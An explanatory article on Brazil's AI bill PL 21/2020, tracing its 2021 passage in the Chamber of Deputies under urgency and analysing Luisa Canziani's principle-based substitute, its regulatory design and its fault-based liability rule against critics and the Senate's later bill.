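# Luisa Canziani's substitute to Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020 and its approval by the Chamber of Deputies in 2021

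## How did PL 21/2020 reach the floor of the Chamber of Deputies?

PL 21/2020 (*Projeto de Lei*, or Bill, no. 21 of 2020) proposed general rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará and member of the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), introduced it on 4 February 2020 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. On 29 September 2021, the Chamber passed a substitute text by another deputy, Luisa Canziani, which relied on principles and left regulation to the bodies that already oversee each sector. The bill then went to the Senate, which approved a different AI bill in its place in December 2024.

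The Chamber held two votes on PL 21/2020 in 2021. On 6 July, deputies approved a request to fast-track the bill, and on 29 September they voted on the bill itself. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology policy, lists both dates as approvals of the bill, but the July vote did not decide its content.

### Bismarck's bill

The original text had 16 articles, and much of it stated values. Article 3 required anyone interpreting the law to consider AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness, growth and human development. Article 4 listed the foundations for using AI in Brazil, including innovation, free enterprise, human rights, non-discrimination and data protection. Article 5 set goals such as higher productivity, better public services and smaller social and regional inequalities. The remaining articles contained principles for responsible use, rights for people with a stake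 in an AI system, duties for those who build or run one, and guidelines for federal, state and municipal governments.

The bill placed the duties on "AI agents", by which it meant people and organisations, public or private, not the autonomous software now called by that name. Bismarck divided them into development agents, who plan, build, test and deploy a system, and operation agents, who monitor and run it. He also defined an "AI impact report" as a document in which agents describe a system's life cycle and how they manage its risks at each stage, including risks to security and privacy. Public authorities could ask agents to publish these reports.

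Other legislators also proposed AI bills. *Inteligência artificial* (Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves, 2020) already discussed Bismarck's bill alongside two from the Senate. By July 2021 the Chamber had four AI bills and the Senate had three. The Chamber attaches bills on the same subject to one another so that deputies can consider them together, and it grouped PLs 240/20, 4.120/20 and 1.969/21 with PL 21/2020.

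### Committees, rapporteurs and the fast track

A Brazilian bill normally spends most of its time in committee. The Speaker sends it to the committees that cover its subjects. Each committee's chair picks a deputy, called the rapporteur, to study the bill and write an opinion, which the committee then votes on. The Committee on Constitution and Justice checks whether the bill is constitutional. Many bills never reach the full house, because the rules let committees approve or reject them without a floor vote unless enough deputies appeal. The Chamber (Câmara dos Deputados) counted 114 bills that committees approved this way in 2021.

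PL 21/2020 was due to go through three committees: science and technology, labour, and constitution and justice. Canziani, a first-term deputy from Paraná who then belonged to the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB), was its rapporteur in the science and technology committee. By 2025 she had moved to another party, the PSD, and was to chair the special committee examining the Senate's later AI bill, according to Congresso em Foco (2025), a news site that covers the Brazilian Congress.

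A rapporteur can recommend a bill as it stands, propose changes to it, or offer a complete new text in its place, called a substitute (*substitutivo*). When a bill reaches the floor, other deputies may propose amendments, and the rapporteur gives an opinion on those too. If she accepts some of them, she can include them in a revised version of the whole text, called a global substitute subamendment (*subemenda substitutiva global*). Deputies voted on a text of this kind in September 2021.

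The Chamber votes first on the main text, leaving out any amendment or passage for which a party has obtained a separate vote (*destaque*). A party can therefore support a bill as a whole and still try to remove one article from it. Deputies followed most of this sequence on 6 July 2021 for an unrelated bill on the compulsory licensing of patents in health emergencies. The rapporteur, Aécio Neves, gave an opinion on the bill and then on five floor amendments. Party leaders advised their members how to vote on the substitute, excluding the parts reserved for separate votes, and the PDT withdrew its request for a separate vote.

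Urgency lets the full Chamber vote on a bill without waiting for each committee to vote in turn, because a rapporteur can deliver the missing committee opinions on the floor. Under Article 155 of the Chamber's rules, an absolute majority of deputies (257 of the 513), or party leaders who represent that many, can ask for a bill to go straight onto the floor agenda. An absolute majority of the Chamber must then approve the request. Approval does not set a date for the vote.

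On 29 September, the day of the final vote, the order of the day still listed all three committees' opinions on PL 21/2020 as pending. The specialist committee on technology had held a hearing on the bill, but none of the three had voted on a text.

### The urgency vote of 6 July 2021

The Chamber approved urgency request no. 1.150/21 on 6 July 2021, with Arthur Lira as Speaker. Article 155 required signatures from a majority of deputies, or from leaders representing a majority, so the request had broad backing before the vote.

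The deputies met by video link, using a remote system that the Chamber had set up for the Covid-19 pandemic, and the AI request was one of many items in the session. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), the official summary of the day's speeches, lists five deputies who spoke on the request: Bohn Gass and Henrique Fontana of the Workers' Party (PT), Vicentinho Júnior of the Liberal Party (PL), Wolney Queiroz of Bismarck's own PDT and Talíria Petrone of the Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL). All five gave *orientação de bancada*, the advice that parties give their members just before a vote.

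Some of them used their turns to raise other matters. Fontana called for the impeachment of President Jair Bolsonaro, Vicentinho Júnior congratulated a mayor on vaccinating everyone over 18, and Petrone asked the chair to publish the agenda with proper notice. Neither Bismarck nor Canziani appears among the speakers on the request, although Canziani spoke later in the session on urgency for a bill about vaccinating pregnant women. Deputies also considered urgency requests on sports law and on a prize for women in science.

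The summary doesn't include a tally or record how each party advised its members to vote, so it doesn't show whether the left opposed urgency or the parties agreed on it. The Chamber sometimes approves urgency by symbolic vote, without recording names, so the 257-vote threshold doesn't prove that anyone counted the votes. In 2019, it used a symbolic vote to approve urgency for a bill on guns on rural properties, according to Congresso em Foco.

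### Twelve weeks of argument

The science and technology committee held a public hearing on the bill on 8 July, two days after the urgency vote. Much of the discussion was about whether Congress should be moving so fast. ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, took part and published an account of the hearing.

Industry representatives disagreed about regulation. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of information technology companies, said his organisation was "very opposed to any type of regulation". He argued that the data protection law and the consumer code already covered several of the points in the bills, and that adding more rules would strain a fast-changing sector. Ítalo Nogueira of Assespro, another industry federation, preferred to improve the bills. He wanted Congress to regulate the use of AI but not research and development, with lighter penalties and more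 public support for the industry. Loren Spíndola, for ABES, also asked for changes but saw a reason for a national law, since some state legislatures had begun to write their own AI rules and a federal framework would give companies legal certainty. Research centres with products to sell also took part. The slides of Paulo Curado, innovation director of the private centre CPQD, cover its work on speech recognition and fraud detection (Curado, in *Inteligência Artificial*).

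The academics and civil society groups were more worried about the pace. Fábio Cozman, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Center at the University of São Paulo, pointed out that the European Union expected to spend two or three years discussing its own proposal. He also warned against rules that could hold Brazil back, whereas Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS, an internet research institute, wanted a stricter law. Rodrigues spoke of an "abyss" between companies' ethical promises and the discriminatory use of AI, and asked Congress to go beyond ethics to rights and obligations. His models for the process were Brazil's 2014 internet law (*Marco Civil da Internet*) and 2018 data protection law (LGPD), both of which he described as the product of broad, participatory debate.

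Canziani answered the complaint at the hearing. She said deputies had approved urgency partly to take the discussion to the full house and "give prominence to the agenda". She promised a lot of dialogue and listening so that the text would be "ripe for voting" when its turn came. A week later, the Senate held a themed debate on the subject at the request of Eduardo Gomes and other senators. The Senado Federal's record of the debate, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), notes that PL 21/2020 was moving under urgency in the Chamber.

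Two long written submissions took the critics' case further. One came from a network of judges, lawyers and computer scientists working with a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. They wrote it in 2021, before the floor vote, and spoke for themselves, not for FGV. In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) called urgency incompatible with the debate the subject needed, since there was not yet even a minimal consensus on it. They asked for more hearings, new public consultations and a dedicated working group. Like Cozman, they compared Brazil's process with Europe's, where the proposed AI regulation had followed a consultation with 1,215 responses, 406 from individual citizens and 352 from companies or trade associations.

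The European comparison is a fair one for the breadth of consultation, but less so for the time a bill should take. The European proposal included outright bans and fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Bismarck's bill had no penalties at all, a gap that Salomão and colleagues themselves criticised. (Nogueira's request for lighter punishments presumably referred to the attached bills.)

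Data Privacy Brasil (2021), which combines a training school with a non-profit research association, sent the other submission after its founder, Bruno Bioni, had spoken at a hearing of the science and technology committee. It warned that Brazil risked joining the regulatory debate late and did not object to Congress legislating on AI. But it complained that Bismarck's bill relied too much on principles and had too little force, and that the goals in Article 5 were too economic. Its proposed additions included a principle of precaution, which would require anyone planning to use an AI system to first weigh its benefits against the risks to fundamental rights and, in grave cases, not to use it. A separate principle of prevention would require tests and audits to continue once the system was running.

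Salomão and colleagues considered the bill clearly binding because Article 9 imposed duties on both public and private agents, and even the principles in Article 6 were mandatory. Data Privacy Brasil thought principles of that kind were too weak to bind anyone in practice, but both groups wanted an enforceable law.

Canziani's text differed from Bismarck's bill even in its title. His bill set out "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI, while the approved text, in the copy from the Câmara dos Deputados (2023), sets out "foundations, principles and guidelines" for its development and application. Business associations backed her substitute with a manifesto shortly before the vote. Their support is consistent with their sector's position in July, when even the companies that accepted a law wanted a light one. Canziani defended her text on the floor, saying that it took the best of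 international experience in regulating AI, as Congresso em Foco reported.

Her answer to the charge of haste was stronger for the bill as a whole than for the substitute. The bill had been public for 17 months before the urgency vote, and outsiders then had twelve more weeks to comment, which some used well. But both submissions were about Bismarck's articles, not the ones on which deputies voted. A committee vote on the substitute would have given critics a fixed text to answer and a chance to change it before it reached the floor, but urgency meant that no committee vote was needed.

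Opponents of an immediate vote tried once more to delay it on the day itself, with a request to take PL 21/2020 off the agenda. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) opens with party leaders advising their members on that request.

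## What did the substitute ask of AI companies and regulators?

The text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate, dated 30 September 2021, has ten articles, six fewer than Bismarck's bill. Apart from its rules on liability for harm, it places few direct duties on companies. Much of it covers when and how public authorities may regulate them. It creates no AI regulator, bans no use of AI and contains no penalties. *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), a note published the following week by the law firm TozziniFreire, described the approved version, like the first, as proposing only basic principles. That is roughly right for companies, although Article 8 would have let regulators add duties later.

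### Which systems the text covered

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that processes data based on objectives set by humans and can "learn to perceive and interpret" its surroundings. The system interacts with them by making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. Examples of the techniques it may use include machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation.

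Much of this wording came from abroad. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already centred on human-defined objectives and on predictions, recommendations and decisions. The list of techniques closely follows an annex to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. Unlike those two definitions, the Brazilian one required a system to learn, and a final paragraph excludes automation that runs only on pre-programmed parameters and has no capacity to learn.

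The exclusion keeps ordinary software out of the law, but it is hard to reconcile with the list of techniques. An expert system that applies rules written by specialists uses logic but may never learn, so Article 2 seems both to include it and to exclude it. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a statistical model that a company fits to old data and then freezes, because all the learning took place before anyone used it.

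In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a submission from the research institute IRIS to a Senate commission of jurists, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues accepted both the exclusion and the open list of techniques but objected that the text defined little else. The European proposal had 44 definitions, covering suppliers, importers, users and types of data, while the Chamber's text had one. Canziani had dropped Bismarck's definitions of development and operation agents, but her articles still refer to "agents" in the chain of development and operation. The text also leaves unclear whether it applies to a foreign company that serves Brazilians from abroad, whereas the European proposal settled the equivalent question.

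### Aims, foundations and codes of conduct

The aims in Article 3 include competitiveness, productivity, a place for Brazil in global value chains, better public services and environmental protection. Bismarck's original bill also aimed to reduce social and regional inequalities. The substitute dropped that goal, though it still refers to "inclusive" economic development.

Article 4 sets out fifteen foundations for developing and using AI. They include free enterprise, freedom of business models, human rights, privacy, national defence, and consistency with five existing laws, including the data protection law (LGPD) and the consumer code. A foundation guides how judges and officials read the rest of a law but doesn't by itself forbid anything. Article 4 therefore doesn't forbid using AI for abusive market practices, although The Rio Times reported that the bill would. It only lists protection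 against such practices as a foundation and refers to the 2011 competition law, and any prohibition would come from that law.

One of the foundations in Article 4 encourages self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice, which "may serve as indicative elements of conformity". A company could therefore point to its code as evidence that it had complied with the law. Because the text says "may", a regulator or judge could give the code little weight. But the text doesn't require anyone independent to approve a code or check that the company follows it.

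### Eight principles of unequal force

Article 5 contains eight principles. The first, beneficial purpose, is that AI systems should seek good results for humanity, which would be hard to enforce. The second, human centrality, calls for respect for dignity, privacy and fundamental rights, all of which Brazilian law already protects.

The wording on discrimination is weak. Article 5's non-discrimination principle calls for "mitigation of the possibility" that people will use systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends. A company could argue that it had done enough by making such use less likely. The neutrality principle is only a "recommendation" that developers and operators try to find and reduce biases that conflict with existing law.

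Silva and colleagues thought these two clauses left dangerous gaps. They argued that the wording conflicted with the constitution and with the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil brought into force domestically in January 2022, after the Chamber's vote. They wanted an explicit principle of anti-racism. Other laws would still have prohibited discrimination, but the clauses created no firm duty to look for bias before a system harmed someone.

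Transparency is the only principle that Article 5 words as a right. People may obtain clear and accurate information in three cases:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot;
- about the identity of the company, or the individual working alone, that operates the system;
- about the general criteria that guide the system, if it poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights.

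Trade and industrial secrets limit the right in all three cases, and the text repeats the limit for the third. Other laws can also create exceptions.

Two principles come closer to duties on companies. Security and prevention calls for technical and organisational measures to manage risk throughout a system's life, but only by means that are reasonable, available and economically viable. This goes some way towards the principle of prevention that Data Privacy Brasil had requested, without the tests and audits. Its proposed principle of precaution, which could have kept a dangerous system out of use altogether, doesn't appear. Responsible innovation requires those who develop or operate systems in use to document how they manage them internally. It doesn't require them to publish the documents, and the "AI impact report" in Bismarck's bill has disappeared. (The Chamber also rejected an amendment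 on impact studies.)

The last principle, data availability, favours developers. Training an AI system on copyrighted data, databases and texts doesn't infringe copyright under this principle, as long as it doesn't affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The substitute gives authors no payment and no way to opt out. How far the principle protects developers would depend on how courts interpret "normal exploitation". A publisher could argue that a system trained on its books competes with them, while a developer could reply that nobody reads the training copies in place of the originals.

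### How a regulator could act

Canziani's text left regulation to the bodies that already oversee each sector. Under Article 6, they could write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. On a strict reading, a new kind of harm that no law yet covered would not have justified such rules.

The regulator had to match its intervention to each system's concrete risk and the probability of that risk. It had to weigh the risk against the system's social and economic benefits, and compare it with the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. This comparison stops a regulator from rejecting a new tool for errors that the old one makes more often, but it could also protect a system that discriminates just as much as the one it replaces.

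Before adopting a rule, the regulator had to gather evidence, hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis, a study of the rule's likely costs and effects. Silva and colleagues welcomed the analysis as a chance for civil society to take part, but warned that it must not become an obstacle to regulation. The substitute did not require companies to carry out a comparable study before releasing a risky system.

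Authorities had to encourage innovation in low-risk systems through flexible methods, such as the regulatory sandbox named in Article 7, in which companies test products under supervision and special rules. When a regulator found high risk in a particular case, it could request information about security and prevention measures and related safeguards. Trade secrets limited this power too. The substitute doesn't list high-risk uses or give criteria for identifying them.

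Article 8 required the sector bodies to monitor how companies managed the risks of particular systems, establish "rights, duties and responsibilities", and recognise self-regulatory institutions. The power to establish duties could have produced binding obligations, though only within the limits of Article 6. All three tasks depended on further regulation by the federal executive, for which the text set no deadline. Under Article 10, the law would have taken effect 90 days after publication, whether or not those rules were ready.

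Article 9 classified AI as informatics, a subject the constitution already reserves for federal legislation. This addressed the software industry's worry about separate state laws. States and municipalities still had a role in promoting AI, and Article 7 gave every level of government guidelines on research, worker training, education and the use of AI in public services.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on its past loans and uses it to refuse someone credit. Article 2 would cover this model, which learns from data, but not a fixed table of points that staff drew up by hand. The Central Bank, which supervises Brazilian banks, would be the natural regulator. The data protection authority (ANPD) would keep its powers over the applicant's personal data, and the substitute has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two.

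If the Central Bank found that the model posed a high risk, it could ask how the bank detected and reduced errors. Article 6 gave it no power to suspend the model, audit it or fine the bank, so it would need to use banking law for that. The Central Bank could also propose a new duty, such as testing credit models for racial bias. But it would first have to show that existing law couldn't be enforced without that duty, weigh the risk against benefits such as cheaper credit, compare the model with older scoring methods, and complete the consultation and impact analysis.

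Under the substitute, a loan applicant could find out which company operated the AI system that assessed her. If she applied through a chatbot, she could also learn that she was dealing with AI, but that right didn't cover a model that scored her in the background. If the model posed a relevant risk to her fundamental rights, she could learn its general criteria, for example that it considered income and repayment history. The bill didn't entitle her to know why the model had refused her in particular, or to have the decision reviewed.

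She would have had a better chance under the LGPD. Article 20 of that law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, and ask about the criteria and procedures behind them. The bill didn't repeal Article 20 and listed consistency with the LGPD among its foundations, so Silva and colleagues overstated the likely effect of its narrower transparency rule when they called it a step backwards. Their criticism of the word "solely" is more troubling, because a bank could argue that Article 20 no longer applied if an employee approved the model's recommendation. The bill had no right of review to cover such cases.

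### Principles or enforceable duties?

According to The Rio Times, Canziani's main argument for a flexible law was that AI keeps changing. Detailed rules might soon be out of date, but principles could last, and regulators who knew their sectors could supply the details.

Canziani claimed to have drawn on the best international experience. The OECD's influence is easy to see in the substitute's definition of AI and its principles, but the comparison with Europe's risk-based approach is weaker. The European proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, banned those in the top level and imposed obligations on high-risk systems. Canziani adopted the idea that regulation should be proportionate to risk, but the only specific consequence of high risk in her text was that an authority could ask for information.

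Pinheiro (2024), in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*, gives the fullest defence of the approved text. Guilherme Pinheiro is a law professor and a legislative consultant to the Chamber, so he was assessing his employer's work. He quotes the bill's justification, which was inspired by American discussions of sectoral rules and called self-regulation a "more adequate path" than rules the state simply imposes. In his view, the text combines the three layers that good AI regulation needs: companies' own ethical codes, self-regulation that the state recognises, and intervention by public authorities, which he sees in Article 8.

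Pinheiro also defends the substitute's lack of bans. He points out that the European proposal's ban on manipulative AI depended on proof of harm, which is hard to establish when several systems contribute to the harm. He argues that Brazil could still ban particular uses through later laws or regulation.

But part of his argument counts against the bill. He says ethical codes are not sufficient regulation because nobody can force companies to follow them. He adds that AI lacks the established standards that have made self-regulation work in Brazilian advertising. The model he favours also depends on sanctions that become tougher when milder measures fail. The approved text has no sanctions of its own, so enforcement in its third layer would have depended entirely on the powers each regulator already had.

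IRIS's main criticism was the same. Silva and colleagues accepted that codes of conduct could help alongside binding controls, but thought voluntary codes alone might discourage compliance, since companies would face no serious consequences for ignoring them. They proposed mandatory impact reports, which Brazil already used in environmental and data protection law, and human supervision throughout the life of systems that could affect fundamental rights. They also wanted limits on excessively risky uses, and singled out facial recognition in public security because of its errors and abuses against Black people.

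The earlier submission by Salomão and colleagues of the FGV network applies only partly to the approved text. Their criticism that Bismarck's bill lacked penalties still applies, because Canziani didn't add any, but she removed the list of duties that had led them to consider the bill binding.

The lawyers Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues tried to strengthen the substitute while keeping its approach. Their *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20* proposed extra chapters requiring anyone releasing or operating a high-risk system to first analyse its impact, check its training data for bias, document how it worked and test its accuracy and security. A law or a regulator would decide which systems were high-risk. Self-regulatory institutions would need a complaints platform, independent analysts from different parts of society and six-monthly reports to the science ministry.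 These chapters contained no fines either, but they show that sectoral regulation could include much clearer duties than Canziani's text did.

In a dissertation at the University of Brasília, Oliveira Neto compared five sets of AI rules using the theory of responsive regulation, in which regulators begin with persuasion and turn to tougher methods if it fails. PL 21/2020 scored low on one of the two main measures because it relied too heavily on self-regulation. A resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice also scored low, but because it relied mainly on commands and controls. Only the Senate's later bill, PL 2338/2023, met the dissertation's overall standard.

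### The Senate's alternative

The Senate approved PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to human life and fundamental rights, with different rules for each class. Shortly before the vote, Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, presented a detailed version in committee (Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*). His version would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by the ANPD. Correio Braziliense (2025) described the same arrangement after the Senate vote.

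Gomes's version kept an important part of Canziani's design by leaving sector bodies to write and enforce the specific rules for their own fields, while the ANPD would issue general ones. Where no sector body existed, the ANPD would also act as regulator, with full powers to inspect and punish. Canziani's text had no such fallback for systems like general-purpose chatbots.

Gomes's version also banned some uses, including social scoring by public authorities when it is illegitimate or disproportionate. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems before releasing them and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. Gomes still presented his text as less precautionary than Europe's. He had changed the initial assessment of a system's risk level from a legal obligation to a good practice.

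The refused borrower's rights would depend largely on whether regulators treated bank credit as an essential service, since the committee text classes systems that decide access to such services as high-risk. If they did, she could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human review. The rights to an explanation and to contest the result cover a system's recommendations as well as its decisions, so the bank couldn't avoid them by having an employee sign the refusal. The provision on human review mentions only decisions, so the bank could argue that it didn't apply to a recommendation an employee had approved.

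## Who would have paid when an AI system caused harm?

Canziani's text would have required people injured by an AI system to show that somebody had acted intentionally or negligently before they could be compensated. It made exceptions for consumers, for people harmed by public services, and for cases where another law set a different rule. Brazil already had several such laws, and it was unclear how many of them would still have applied to AI.

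### The rule and its exceptions

Article 6, item VI of the bill that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate requires public authorities to make fault (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) the basis of rules on the liability of AI "agents", "unless the law provides otherwise". Rule-makers must also consider how far each agent actually took part, which harms they want to prevent or repair, and how agents can show that they complied with the rules through reasonable efforts, in line with international standards and best market practices.

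Under the last criterion, a company accused of negligence could have replied that it had followed its industry's own code of conduct.

Bismarck's bill had no such default. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022) point out in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* that the bill made agents liable for an AI system's decisions under existing law and according to their functions. They thought this original wording was far from ideal but less worrying than Canziani's.

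Paragraph 3 of Article 6 makes an exception for consumers. An agent must compensate them whether or not it was at fault, but only to the extent of its "effective participation" in the harmful event, and in keeping with the Consumer Code. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm that their agents cause to others. "Agents" here means people who work for these organizations, not AI developers and operators. The organization can recover the money from the person responsible if that person acted with intent or negligence. The paragraph copies the constitution's rule on state liability, which doesn't generally require the victim to prove fault.

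### Fault and risk in existing law

Article 927 of Brazil's Civil Code provides for both fault-based and strict liability. Its main clause requires anyone who causes harm through an unlawful act, which includes negligence, to repair that harm. Its sole paragraph imposes strict liability, which requires only harm and causation, when another law specifies it or when an activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. The Code doesn't list these activities, so a judge has to decide whether a particular use of AI is one of them.

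Four specialists in civil liability discussed this clause on 13 May 2022, at a hearing of the commission of jurists that the Senate had appointed to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other bills. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Nelson Rosenvald of the civil liability institute Iberc argued that the clause could cover activities that are not dangerous in the everyday sense. In his view, the potential to cause many harms, or serious ones, is enough, so a system that discriminates could qualify. Caitlin Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro cautioned that scholars had developed the clause extensively but courts had applied it very little.

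The Consumer Code is more generous to victims. Even when they are not at fault, suppliers are liable for defective products and services, meaning those that lack the safety people can reasonably expect. Liability is also joint, so a consumer can claim the whole loss from any supplier in the chain, including the program's developer (Polla, 2025, *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*). Self-employed professionals are an exception to no-fault liability, so a doctor who follows an AI system's bad advice would normally be liable only for negligence. But Gisela Sampaio, a law professor and practising lawyer, told the hearing that the doctor couldn't excuse himself by blaming the app.

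The data protection law (LGPD) has its own liability rules, which require those who control or process personal data to pay for harm caused by unlawful processing and let a judge shift the burden of proof to them. Scholars disagree about whether this liability depends on fault. Polla argues that courts should take the LGPD into account when deciding who pays for harm caused by AI systems, because these systems often use personal data.

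### "Unless the law provides otherwise"

On the simplest reading, item VI leaves all these rules in place, because the risk clause in Article 927 and the Consumer Code's rules are both legal provisions that depart from fault. Item VI would then matter only where no strict liability rule applied. It is also addressed to authorities writing new rules rather than to judges applying existing ones.

But a company could have argued that the new default narrowed the risk clause. Paragraphs 3 and 4 preserve strict liability for two groups, which would be unnecessary if every existing strict liability rule survived. Article 4 names five laws, but not the Civil Code. On this reading, Congress had considered AI specifically and chosen fault-based liability for everyone outside the exceptions.

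The first reading fits the words better. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto treat the two paragraphs as merely repeating the Consumer Code and the constitution, and legislators often repeat existing law, so the repetition proves little. Still, the second reading could have influenced judges. The risk clause requires them to decide which activities are risky, and a new law that made fault the norm for AI would have given them a reason to decide that a given system was not risky.

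Anderson Schreiber, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the Federal Senate hearing that the default made little sense as an instruction to legislators, because a later law would have to set the actual liability rule and would make the default unnecessary. He is right that one ordinary law can't bind the next, but the default might still have influenced judges.

Rosenvald pointed out that fault-based liability can include presumed fault, where the defendant has to prove that it took proper care. Item VI doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, so a later law could have shifted it to companies and still complied with the fault-based default.

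### A hypothetical loss of R$100,000

Suppose an AI system injures someone and causes R$100,000 in losses. The developer's mistakes account for 70 per cent of the harm and the operator's for 30 per cent. Suppose also that courts treat "effective participation" as a cap on what each owes the victim.

The table compares four versions of the case. In the first, a driverless loader in a company's private yard hits a passer-by, and there is no consumer relation. In the second and third, the victim is the operator's customer. In the fourth, the operator is a public hospital.

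| Injured person | Must she prove fault? | What she can claim | If the developer can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander under the fault default | Yes, against each company | R$70,000 from the developer and R$30,000 from the operator | R$30,000, if the operator was negligent |
| Consumer under paragraph 3 | No | R$70,000 from the developer and R$30,000 from the operator | R$30,000 |
| Consumer under joint liability | No | R$100,000 from either company | R$100,000 from the operator |
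| Patient of a public hospital under paragraph 4 | No | R$100,000 from the hospital | R$100,000 from the hospital |

The bystander has the weakest position. If she can prove that the operator skipped maintenance but can't show what went wrong in the developer's software, she receives R$30,000. If she can't prove negligence by either company, she receives nothing. A judge who applied the Civil Code's risk clause could instead order full compensation without proof of fault. (Many real bystanders would do better than this one, because the Consumer Code extends its protection to anyone injured by a defective product or service supplied to consumers.)

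The supposed exception could have left consumers worse off. Under joint liability, an operator that paid the full R$100,000 could claim R$70,000 back from the developer, and would bear the loss if the developer was bankrupt or out of reach abroad. Under paragraph 3, the consumer would bear that loss. She would also need to prove the 70–30 split, which Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto expected to be difficult with systems this complex. Because paragraph 3 refers to the Consumer Code, a judge could have held that the limit applied only when the companies divided the compensation between themselves. But companies would have relied on the paragraph's wording, which limits what each agent owes for harm to consumers.

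The patient can claim the whole sum from the hospital, which could then try to recover the developer's share by proving fault. Her claim isn't certain to succeed either. Rosenvald noted that some courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, still require fault when the state harms someone by failing to act. If staff ignored a warning from the system, the hospital's lawyers could describe the case as an omission.

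The hospital might also argue that software isn't one of its "agents". The Civil Code makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes even if they chose and supervised them carefully, and Rosenvald suggested that a hospital that delegates part of an operation to a robot should be liable in the same way.

### Could victims have proved fault?

Critics attacked item VI soon after the vote. In October 2021, specialists warned the Senate in an open letter of "generalised" freedom from liability (*irresponsabilização generalizada*). Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto report that the letter recommended the wording of an amendment by Bohn Gass that the Chamber had rejected. Under the amendment, the choice between fault and strict liability would have depended on the type of AI, its risk, its autonomy and the nature of the agents involved.

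Their most practical objection was about evidence. Mulholland told the Senado Federal hearing that a victim might be unable to find out why an opaque system had produced a harmful result, let alone whose negligence had caused it. Schreiber had made a similar point in a 2021 article, describing victims as vulnerable because they lacked information. Filipe Medon, another civil-law scholar, added that year that designers, programmers, operators and users could all influence a system, but the bill didn't specify which of them it meant.

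Brazil's civil procedure code reduces the problem somewhat, since a judge can shift the burden of proof when the other side can obtain the evidence much more easily, but the victim would have to persuade the judge to do it. Under strict liability, the victim would not need to prove negligence, but she would still need to show that the system caused her injury, and the system's opacity can make that hard too.

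The scholars also objected that the default went against the direction of Brazilian law. Schreiber said that the law, if it favored either standard, favored strict liability for activities that carried more than ordinary risk. Sampaio's impression was that courts now heard more strict-liability cases than fault cases because of the Consumer Code.

Their third complaint was that no single rule could suit all of AI. Schreiber compared it to choosing one liability rule for every technique in medicine. Sampaio contrasted a fully self-driving car, an app that recommends treatments to a doctor, and an app that recommends films. This is a good argument against making fault-based liability the default, but it also weakens the case for making strict liability the default. Schreiber accepted that and opposed any uniform rule. Mulholland wanted strict liability as the general rule, with room for exceptions.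 Fernandes (2022) rejected the choice between fault and strict liability as a mistaken dichotomy in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, submitted to the commission later that month.

Supporters of light regulation argued that heavy legal burdens would hold back innovation. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto summarise a 2021 article in which the law professor Ana Frazão replied that this argument mainly served large companies that benefited from keeping their practices obscure, and that small firms needed clear rules to compete with them. Rosenvald also disputed the economics, arguing that strict liability gives companies a stronger incentive to manage risk, especially if judges treat the most careful ones more favourably.

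The other defence of item VI is that it is fair to companies. A developer can't supervise everyone who uses its model, so it seems reasonable to limit its liability to the harm it caused. Joint liability can produce the same split later, when the company that paid recovers the other's share. Rosenvald considered this an advantage of strict liability, because the victim is paid before the companies argue about blame. The disagreement is over who should bear the loss when one company can't pay. Under joint liability, a small developer responsible for 10 per cent of the harm could face a claim for all of it, which might well discourage it from entering the market. If its liability were capped at its share, the victim would bear the shortfall instead.

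In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of listed high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other significant losses. For other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved it had taken care. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly liable to the victim. Canziani's liability rules did not distinguish between systems by risk or presume fault.

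### What the jurists and the Senate proposed instead

Laura Schertel Mendes, Frazão and Medon, who had all criticised the Chamber's text, served on the Senate's commission of jurists, with Mendes as rapporteur. At the May hearing, Schreiber and Mulholland advised the commission to leave civil liability out of the bill. Schreiber feared that the detail needed to cover it properly would dominate the bill, and Mulholland thought it too early for Brazil to follow Europe in grading liability by risk.

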